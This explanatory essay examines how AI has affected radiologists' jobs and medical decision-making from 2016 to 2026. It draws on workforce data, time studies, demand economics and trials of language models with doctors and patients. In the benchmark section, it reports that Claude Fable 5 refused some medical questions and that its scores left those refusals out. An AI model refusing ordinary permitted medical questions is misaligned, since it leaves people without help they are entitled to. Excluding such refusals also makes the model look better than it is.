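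Another panellist, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that AI is wrong about only 3 in 10,000 negative mammograms from women who aren't at high risk. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, Lubarsky later said that people had misrepresented these remarks, which concerned a narrow group of patients.

The error rate of 3 in 10,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the women were followed. In MASAI, almost 18 in 10,000 women screened by two radiologists developed cancer before their next screening. The lower rate is about a sixth of that, so it probably comes from a shorter follow-up or from women at lower risk.

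Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, argued that the savings would be small. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that radiologists account for less than 1% of that system's $9.2 billion budget, or less than $92 million a year. The system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, so replacing every radiologist would cover at most about 8% of it, although a hospital manager might still want the savings.

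Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, says that without a radiologist, the hospital, the doctor and the software company could each blame the others when a missed diagnosis harms a patient.

The evidence on breast screening supports Katz more than Suhail conceded in reply. PRAIM's calculation suggests that a programme could have software alone read more than half of its mammograms and still find more cancers than two unaided radiologists would. But two radiologists would still read the rest, and the software in PRAIM had a safety net. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so under Katz's plan no radiologist would read most women's mammograms, and neither trial tested that in practice.

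Katz's phrase "a great deal of radiologists" also covers much more than mammograms. The approved autonomous products can clear some normal chest X-rays and screening mammograms, but none of them can report a CT scan of the abdomen. Even for mammograms, software with a better average score may miss cancers that a person would see. In Langlotz's example, software finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, but a radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the software missed. Whether that is worth the radiologist's time depends on how many more cancers they could find by doing something else.

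### Software that drafts the report

American companies are also developing software that drafts the whole radiology report. A radiologist has to edit and approve each draft, so these products are assistive, but they cover much more of the reading than a program that looks for one disease.

In June 2026, the FDA gave Aidoc a "breakthrough device" designation for software that drafts chest X-ray reports and covers more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its drafting software on 27 November. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but doesn't allow it to sell the product. According to Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), its software is for investigational use only, and just 16% of devices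 with the designation have received marketing authorisation.

In a pilot reader study by Harrison.ai, radiologists who saw a draft report finished their reports in 49% less time. In a separate internal test, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The press release doesn't include how often radiologists left a draft's mistakes uncorrected, which a hospital would need to know before counting the saved time as a gain.

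## 2016 to 2026: demand for radiologists rises as the software improves

The ten years in Hinton's forecast ended in October 2026. Over that decade, American and British hospitals employed more radiologists and still had too few for the scans they were doing. The forecast's dates were wrong, but this is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because demand for scans grew mostly for reasons unrelated to software, and most of the tools hospitals bought have saved radiologists little time.

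### Numbers, vacancies and pay

AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes work by a team at Yale School of Medicine that traced American numbers back to 2010. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* covers the United Kingdom and includes responses from every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS).

| | Start | End | Change |
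|---|---|---|---|
| Practising US radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
| US radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) | +4% |
| US radiology training posts | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) | +33% |
| Permanent NHS radiologists, excluding trainees (full-time equivalent) | 3,705 (2020) | 4,513 (2025) | +22% |

The American headcount stops in 2022, so it can't reflect the newest software. Other counts use different periods and methods, but no count shows a fall. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years.

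The number of working radiologists changes slowly, though, because someone who qualified at 32 in 2015 will probably still be working in 2035, whatever software can do by then. Vacancies and pay change sooner, and in the United States both point to a shortage. About a fifth of the radiology jobs advertised in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey* reports that 67% of radiologists surveyed said their practices were understaffed.

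Radiologists' pay averaged $609,684 in 2025, up 6.6%, while pay for physicians as a whole rose 2%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. These figures come from a survey of nearly 23,000 physicians of all kinds, so they are probably a better guide than the smaller survey that put radiologists' rise at 9%. Radiologists' income in 2025 was 48% above its 2015 level, according to Works in Progress, but consumer prices rose by roughly a third in those years, so the real gain over the decade was about a tenth.

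The Royal College estimates that the UK is short of 2,313 full-time radiologists, or 32% of the number it needs, up from 29% a year earlier. The college campaigns for more radiologists and has changed its method over time, so the trend deserves some caution. Spending is stronger evidence. In 2025 the NHS paid £362 million for outside companies, overtime and temporary doctors to handle the excess work, about twice the 2021 figure and enough to employ 3,033 full-time consultants. Yet 38% of departments had a hiring freeze that year, so the number of radiologists employed depends on hospital budgets as well as the number of scans to be read.

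Training posts in the United States rose again in 2026. The figures in AuntMinnie add up to 1,513, using the table's definition. Posts for new trainees in interventional radiology, where doctors use live images to guide procedures such as unblocking arteries, rose 18%, from 202 to 238, while those in diagnostic radiology rose 2.6%.

American students may have become slightly less keen on radiology. Hospitals failed to fill 25 of the diagnostic posts for new trainees in 2026, compared with one in 2022, and Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a smaller pool of applicants. The change is too small to attribute to AI with any confidence, and 1,741 people still applied for the 1,083 diagnostic posts at the main entry level. In the UK, applicants per post rose from about 4 in 2013 to 11 in 2025.

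### Where the extra demand came from

The number of US radiologists grew roughly as much as one would expect if AI had had no effect. It rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, and the Yale team's numbers imply that the population grew by about 8%, which accounts for two thirds of the rise. Ageing can account for the rest. Older Americans have scans at two or more times the rate of everyone else, according to Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school. People aged 65 and over went from about 13% of the population to about 17% in those years. If they have exactly twice as many scans as younger people, that shift raises scans per person by about 3.5%, almost the same as the rise in radiologists per person.

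The number of radiologists grew only enough to keep up with a larger and older population. But doctors also began to order more scans for patients of the same age, and existing radiologists had to read most of the extra scans. According to *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology* (Hall, 2026), the time it takes to deliver a report rose by 110% over ten years, and 87% of that increase came in 2022 and 2023.

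Much of the growth in scanning in England comes from doctors' habits. The number of complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, rose by 9% in the year to March 2025. CT scans ordered in emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although visits per 100,000 people barely changed. The Royal College attributes the growth to clinical guidelines that call for more scans, new screening programmes and doctors' lower tolerance of risk. Eric Christensen, research director at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute in the United States, described a hurried emergency doctor's reasoning to Issue Number One: "it's easier to just send the patient through the scanner."

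Limited training places explain the shortage more than the demand. A training post created in 2025 produces a radiologist in the early 2030s. The share of American radiologists who leave the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.0% before the pandemic and 2.5% in 2022. With about 38,000 radiologists, that 1.4-point increase means more than 500 extra departures a year, over a third of a year's intake of trainees. When supply is this slow to respond, growing demand raises pay and lengthens waits before it increases the number of radiologists.

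AI may itself have added to demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that approved AI tools have made imaging cheaper and faster and have partly caused the increase in scans. In the British census, among departments that used AI to produce images, more said it had raised their workload than said it had lowered it, probably because faster scanners produce more scans to read. Neither source estimates the size of this effect, and population growth and ageing can explain the American headcount without it.

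### More departments use AI, but few save much time

In 2020, about a third of respondents to an American College of Radiology survey used AI in their clinical work, according to AuntMinnie's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?*. In a more recent, unpublished survey by the college, about two thirds of US radiology departments used it, according to Medical Brief. In the UK, the share of departments using AI rose from 69% in 2024 to 75% in 2025 (the 2024 figure is from AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*).

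A department counts as a user even if it runs only one program on one type of scan. The share of individual radiologists who use AI is lower and less certain. Works in Progress cites an estimate of 48% for 2024, while Issue Number One puts it at around 30% for 2025 without giving a source.

The evidence on whether these tools save time is mixed. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, reviewed 48 studies of AI in clinical use, 33 of which measured time. Twenty-two found a reduction, but only 13 of those reductions were statistically significant. Eight found no saving. In the other three, doctors consulted the AI only after finishing a normal reading, which was bound to take longer. The researchers pooled 12 studies in three analyses and found no significant effect in any.

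Results for reading time alone range from large savings to losses:

| Type of image and software | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D mammograms, suspicious areas marked | 1 min 4 s | 30 s | −53% |
| Chest CT, abnormalities marked | 7 min 1 s | 5 min 28 s | −22% |
| X-rays, fractures marked | 1 min 7 s | 57 s | −15%* |
| Chest CT, alerts for urgent cases | 26 min 30 s | 26 min 18 s | −1%* |
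| Chest CT, alerts at other hospitals | 14 min 33 s | 15 min 36 s | +7% |
| Head CT, alerts for urgent cases | 4 min 50 s | 6 min 14 s | +29%* |

*Not statistically significant.

Alert software is meant to move urgent scans to the front of the queue. It doesn't make reading faster, so a hospital that uses it needs as many radiologists as before. But it can still help patients a great deal. In one study, the typical wait before a radiologist interpreted a scan fell from eight and a half hours to 19 minutes.

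Most of these studies were also weak. Wenderott and colleagues rated only one of the 45 non-randomised studies as having a low risk of bias, and 17 studies did not explain how they had obtained their times. Reviews of single diseases also include conflicting results. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists one study in which AI cut reporting time from 170 seconds to 66, another in which the time fell from 157 seconds to 150, and a third in which the time rose from about 4 minutes to 4.7.

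Large screening programmes offer better data, but not on whether AI helps a radiologist read each mammogram faster. The 44% saving in reading workload in the MASAI trial came mostly from removing a second reader, which is possible only where two radiologists read each mammogram. In the German study, Eisemann and colleagues could not time the radiologists who worked without AI. Radiologists who used it spent less time on mammograms it had labelled normal, but those may have been quicker to read anyway.

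Radiologists who use AI mostly report little change in their workload. In the British census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no difference. One radiologist wrote that checking the software slowed urgent stroke work, because it was often wrong and the radiologist then had to explain why in the report. The answers covered only the previous 12 months, and some departments had barely started using AI. An earlier European Society of Radiology survey of its members had a similar result, with 22.7% of users reporting a significant fall in workload and 69.8% reporting none.

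Software that drafts the report looks more promising. Only 11% of British departments used it, but 24% of those said it had reduced their workload and none said it had increased it. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at Northwestern University reported with the help of AI drafts. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and the radiologists who reviewed the reports found no change in accuracy. This was ordinary clinical work, so 15.5% is a better guide to current savings than the 49% in Harrison.ai's pilot. But it applies only to X-rays, and CT and MRI scans usually take longer to report.

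### What faster reading would do to the number of jobs

Most of these products haven't halved the time it takes to read a scan. If a later one did, the effect on jobs would depend on how much of a radiologist's work is reading scans and how many more scans doctors ordered as a result.

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and reading images is one of a radiologist's tasks. In the 2012 time study, it took up 36% of the working day, but that day included meals, teaching and procedures, so the share is probably higher for many radiologists.

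According to newer figures from the British census, radiologists there spend an estimated 48% of their time on average reporting, 31% alone and 17% with a trainee present. They spend another 16% in meetings where specialists discuss patients' treatment, and 10% advising other doctors and checking their requests for scans. These averages include doctors who spend much of the week on procedures, so 70% of time spent reporting is plausible for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

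If reading takes 36% of the work and AI halves the time it takes, the labour in each scan falls to 1 − 0.36/2 = 0.82 of its old level. Now assume that the cost of a scan to whoever orders it, in money or in waiting, falls in the same proportion. If the elasticity of demand is *ε*, the number of scans rises to 0.82^(−*ε*) times its old level. Total labour is the labour per scan multiplied by the number of scans:

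0.82 × 0.82^(−*ε*) = 0.82^(1−*ε*).

With a 70% share, 0.65 replaces 0.82, and with a 48% share, 0.76 does. The change in total labour is then:

| Elasticity of demand | Reading is 36% of work | Reading is 48% of work | Reading is 70% of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra scans) | −18% | −24% | −35% |
| 0.5 | −9% | −13% | −19% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +10% | +15% | +24% |

The dispute over the 36% therefore affects the size of the change in jobs, but not whether jobs are lost or gained. If reading makes up a larger share of the work, more jobs are lost when the elasticity is below 1 and more are gained when it is above 1.

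The calculation assumes that the rest of the job grows in line with the number of scans, that the elasticity stays the same, and that nothing else changes demand. It also assumes that a saving in radiologists' labour makes a scan cheaper by the same percentage. This is probably the weakest assumption, because a scan also requires a machine, a building and a technologist. If radiologists account for a quarter of the cost, an 18% saving in their labour makes the scan only 4.5% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of scans would rise by about 7%, and radiologists' total labour would fall by 12% instead of rising by 10%. To keep every radiologist in work, the elasticity would have to be above 4.

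Waiting time can have the opposite effect. Where scans pile up because there are too few people to read them, a modest saving in labour could greatly shorten the queue, and doctors who get results the same day may order many more scans. Insured patients often pay little of the price themselves, so demand may depend more on the wait than on the price. I don't know of an estimate of this elasticity that would show which column and row of the table apply.

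Growth in scanning from other causes could offset even a real loss of work. With a 36% share and an elasticity of 0.5, about 10% more scans, from an ageing population or new guidelines, would restore the old amount of work. Complex imaging in the UK has grown by an average of 5.9% a year since 2020. At that rate, this would take less than two years, or almost four with a 70% share. A hospital could therefore adopt software that replaces some radiologists' labour without ever having fewer radiologists than before.

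### The move from film to digital images

Radiology has already had one large rise in productivity. In the early 2000s, hospitals switched from film, which staff had to develop, store and carry around, to digital images. Works in Progress cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the switch, but the hospital laid off no radiologists.

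The median time to report an X-ray also fell, from 76 hours to 38 for patients who had left the emergency department and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to hospital. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%, with no matching rise in visits to doctors. Whole-body CT scans, which doctors had previously reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

One can apply the same arithmetic to these figures, though they come from different places. A 27% rise in productivity cuts the labour per X-ray by 21%, so 60% more X-rays would need 26% more labour. A 98% rise cuts the labour per CT scan almost in half, so 60% more CT scans would need 19% less labour. But CT use probably grew faster than average because of its new uses, so total labour for CT may well have risen too.

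This is good evidence that demand for scans can grow enough to absorb a large saving in labour, but it doesn't prove that faster reports caused the growth. Scanners improved in the same years, and even if shorter waits had caused all of the 60% growth, the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time would be only about 0.5 to 0.7. Digital systems removed chores around the reading but left the reading to radiologists, so every additional scan still needed one to read it. If AI software could report the additional scans on its own, growth in demand would no longer protect radiologists' jobs.

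### Why automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable

In the arithmetic so far, an hour of a radiologist's time is worth the same before and after automation. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, have argued that it can become worth more. They use the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so a product's value depends on every task going well.

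Suppose a patient benefits only if the radiologist reads the scan correctly and then gives the surgeon the right advice, and each happens 80% of the time. The patient benefits in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. If software raises the share of correct readings to 95%, and the radiologist uses the time saved to raise the share of correct advice to 90%, the patient benefits in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of cases. Good advice also becomes more valuable, because less of it is wasted on wrong readings. Raising the share of correct advice by ten percentage points helps 8 more patients in 100 when 80% of readings are correct, and 9.5 more when 95% are.

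A hospital might reasonably pay such a radiologist more than before. But if a later version of the software also gives the right advice 95% of the time, the patient benefits in about 90% of cases without a radiologist. In this model, pay can rise as AI takes over one task after another, then collapse when it takes over the last ones, so rising pay doesn't guarantee that a job is safe.

The argument depends on a radiologist's tasks being hard to separate. If a hospital can have software read the scans and ask the surgeon to decide what to do, the hours it frees for radiologists have no special value. Rising pay fits the model, but an ordinary shortage of radiologists explains it just as well.

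British radiologists have been spending more time on work other than reading scans. Their time on treatment meetings rose from about 4 hours a week in 2015 to 6.4 in 2025. AI probably isn't the reason, since most departments say it has not reduced their workload. But the increase suggests that hospitals would find other work for radiologists who had time to spare.

### Whether the forecast was wrong or early

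People who look back on Hinton's forecast tend to draw one of two conclusions. Some think it was fundamentally wrong because it confused one task with a whole job. Herpfer holds this view and expects doctors to spend more time on their other tasks until AI can do all of them. Gans draws the other conclusion, comparing radiology to a canary in a coal mine. The canary's survival is good evidence that the air is safe, even though its death could have a cause other than gas. Radiologists' work seemed unusually exposed to AI, so the survival of their jobs should make people less worried about other jobs.

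The other conclusion is that Hinton's prediction was early, a view he took himself in May 2025. In 2016 he had compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. He now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images, which would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*.

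That forecast is much weaker than the original because it still includes a role for radiologists. It also no longer implies that there will be fewer of them, since greater efficiency could raise or lower their number, depending on the elasticity of demand.

The survival of radiologists' jobs over the past decade doesn't show which of the two views is right, because AI has not yet made reading scans much faster. Experience from the film era supports the first view, while the possibility that software will report scans by itself supports the second.

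The most useful new data would be radiologists' hours per scan, for each type of scan, in departments that adopt report-drafting software and in similar ones that don't. Suppose the hours fall by a third in the departments that adopt it. If those departments keep hiring as fast as the others, the forecast was wrong about how software of that quality affects jobs. If they leave posts empty when people retire, the forecast was only early. If the hours hardly fall, the forecast remains untested. Some new American practices call themselves "AI-native" and claim to make radiologists more efficient, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026), so they would be a good place to start collecting these data.

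Differences within the profession could show earlier whether software is reducing demand for radiologists. Software that reads images threatens diagnostic radiologists far more than interventional radiologists, who perform procedures. Interventional radiologists' pay rose by 10.8% in 2025, compared with 6.6% for radiology overall, and their training posts also grew faster. One year's figures don't prove that software caused the gap, and demand for the procedures may be growing. But if diagnostic pay began to fall while interventional pay kept rising, ageing and population growth would not explain the difference well, because they raise demand for both.

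National vacancy figures will take longer to interpret. The Neiman Institute projects that the number of American radiologists will grow by nearly 26% by 2055, even with no increase in trainees. It expects imaging to grow by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of scan (Radiology Business, *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*). If radiologists keep leaving at the rate they have since the pandemic, their number will grow by only 20.9%. In both projections, the shortage lasts for decades. If it ended by the early 2030s while scanning was still growing, and before the latest increases in training posts had produced many new radiologists, software would be the most likely cause.

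## 2023 to 2026: language models pass medical exams and are tried with doctors and patients

One objection to programs such as CheXNet was that each covered only a small part of a doctor's work. Large language models have weakened that objection because a single model, trained on huge amounts of text, can answer questions about any branch of medicine.

Since 2023, researchers have given language models to doctors and members of the public to test whether the models help them make better medical decisions. In some experiments, the model did better alone than the people who used it. This seems to undercut a common argument for keeping a doctor in charge, so it matters what "alone" meant in each experiment.

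### Scores on exams and open-ended tests

Exam-style benchmarks now do little to separate the best models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes the older medical benchmarks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. It reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on eight biomedical benchmarks, four of which include images. The model matched or beat the comparison scores, but only after the researchers left out the questions it refused to answer, and a doctor who needs an answer would count those refusals as failures.

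HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests written answers instead. A language model marks each answer for accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. According to The Decoder, its marks match doctors' marks about as often as doctors' marks match each other. In tests from September 2024, doctors could still improve a model's answers by editing them, while doctors who wrote their own answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models outscored the doctors.

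A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected answers from doctors who worked in the relevant specialty, had unlimited time and could search the web. In about a third of the examples, doctors were deliberately trying to make a model fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

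| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

By July 2026 a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*.

OpenAI designed the test, collected the doctors' answers and sells the product that scored highest. The general models in the table beat the doctors by less than five points, if at all. Only GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians had a large lead, and The Decoder questions how much of the extra 11 points comes from the workspace and how much from the benchmark's design.

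A Harvard Medical School study found that language models usually got the final diagnosis right but were worse at differential diagnosis, which is listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). Doctors need that list early on to decide which tests to order.

General models can also read radiology images, but in the RadLE 2.0 benchmark even the best fell well behind the radiologists once the scoring deducted points for confident mistakes.

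### Radiologists who saw a better reader's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) gives the most detailed account of why a good prediction may not help an expert. The study used CheXpert, a Stanford network that reads chest X-rays and is not a language model.

The 227 radiologists in the experiment mostly worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They assessed past Stanford X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image plus CheXpert's predictions, the image plus the patient's clinical history, or all three. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had also seen the clinical history.

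CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with a radiologist's own opinion in the best possible way would have given an AUC of 0.88. But the radiologists were no more accurate on average with the predictions than without them, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists moved their estimates toward CheXpert's predictions. This made them more accurate when CheXpert gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

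Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is correct. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance that this patient has it. The AI also estimates 30%, because of the same shadow. Its prediction adds no information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treated the prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight would go up to 62%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, the radiologist would end up at about 40%. In this case, underweighting the AI reduces the error from double counting, but the estimate is still too high and might lead to an unnecessary scan.

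The radiologists made these mistakes despite a short introduction to CheXpert, in which they read about its accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test. About 60% had also used AI tools for radiology before. Still, 48% were more accurate with CheXpert than without it. Other research cited in the paper found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

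The experiment is a limited guide to current practice because CheXpert dates from 2019 and the main results cover only two broad groups of abnormalities. But the radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford doctors who originally read the X-rays, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

### Doctors with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap between a model alone and the people using it. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references, while the rest had only the references. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training.

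Each doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from. The doctors' median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The transcripts show that the doctors did use ChatGPT, but the published results don't establish why it didn't help them more. Goh and colleagues suggest that how the doctors worded their questions could be part of the reason, since GPT-4's answers depend heavily on wording, and the researchers had refined their own prompt before testing the model alone. The doctors may also have rejected correct suggestions, as the radiologists did with CheXpert.

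The scoring may have helped GPT-4 too, because a model can easily fill in every box on a form, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave out a finding that seems obvious. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors is also imprecise, because the model answered only six cases, three times each. The adjusted lead was 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 30, so the true lead could be small even though the gap in median scores looks large.

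### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied how well people without medical training do when they consult a chatbot at home. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

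Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

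The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions. This makes it possible to see where the information was lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's suggestions to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
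| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to rely on a participant's description. The success rate of participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower. So failing to pick out a good suggestion reduced success more than describing the symptoms badly, though both were serious problems.

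The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, so participants had to choose between good and bad suggestions without knowing how to tell them apart.

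The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a model, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. The groups did about equally well at deciding how urgently to seek help, with 43% of all answers correct. The models alone got 56% of these decisions right, a much less impressive result than their diagnoses.

Two cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. On MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, models sometimes scored over 80% on the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded in that scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and their results for each scenario were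 unrelated to those of real people on this task.

### A second pair of eyes in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes for problems as they type, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal but have to open and acknowledge a red one before they continue, and they still make every decision.

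Penda randomly assigned its officers to work with or without AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

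These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without AI and a treatment error in more than half. Penda's officers therefore had much more room to improve than specialists reading chest X-rays, which may be one reason AI helped them more.

In the first month, officers with AI Consult resolved only slightly more of the problems behind red alerts than officers who couldn't see the alerts. The tool had a larger effect after Penda appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, tracked how often each officer left a red alert unresolved, and showed officers how they ranked. Officers had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

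OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters. The raters judged care from the written notes, so some of the improvement could be due to more complete notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A mostly different team then ran a trial to measure whether patients benefited. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

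Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures but doesn't mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment is reasonable because some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because so few primary care patients have a treatment failure.

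The trial did confirm that the notes were better. An expert panel was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. But the trial found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

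The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel considered their response justified in 28% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, the officers had no extra incentive to use the tool, and greater uptake might have produced a larger effect. Reviewing alerts can't measure how many problems the model missed.

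### Whether the model would do better without the doctor

The results from the X-ray and ChatGPT experiments suggest that AI might do better without the doctor. GPT-4 scored 92% alone and doctors using it scored 76%, so the doctors appear to have made its answers worse.

But GPT-4 worked alone only in the last stage. Someone had already questioned and examined each patient, chosen the laboratory tests and written up the findings that GPT-4 received. The 92% is therefore good evidence that a model can interpret a well-prepared case, but weak evidence that it can look after a patient. If a health service removed the doctor from the whole process, only the patient and a chatbot would remain, which is much closer to the arrangement that Bean and colleagues tested.

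A four-month-old boy came to Penda with a fever and a stuffy nose, and clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold. An alert from AI Consult about his raised heart rate prompted Njeri to check his heart. Njeri heard a possible heart defect through a stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed it. Njeri told Michigan Public that the boy would otherwise have gone home. The software flagged what Njeri had overlooked, but someone still had to measure the heart rate and listen to the chest, because a model can't correct for a sign that nobody has looked for.

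Supporters of more autonomous AI can reply that these experiments used old models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the models of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for missing details. But more medical knowledge alone would have made little difference to the British participants, because the models they used already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. Any large improvement would have to come from better questions and clearer advice. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether newer models' higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users. Repeating their experiment with current models would be an inexpensive way to find out.

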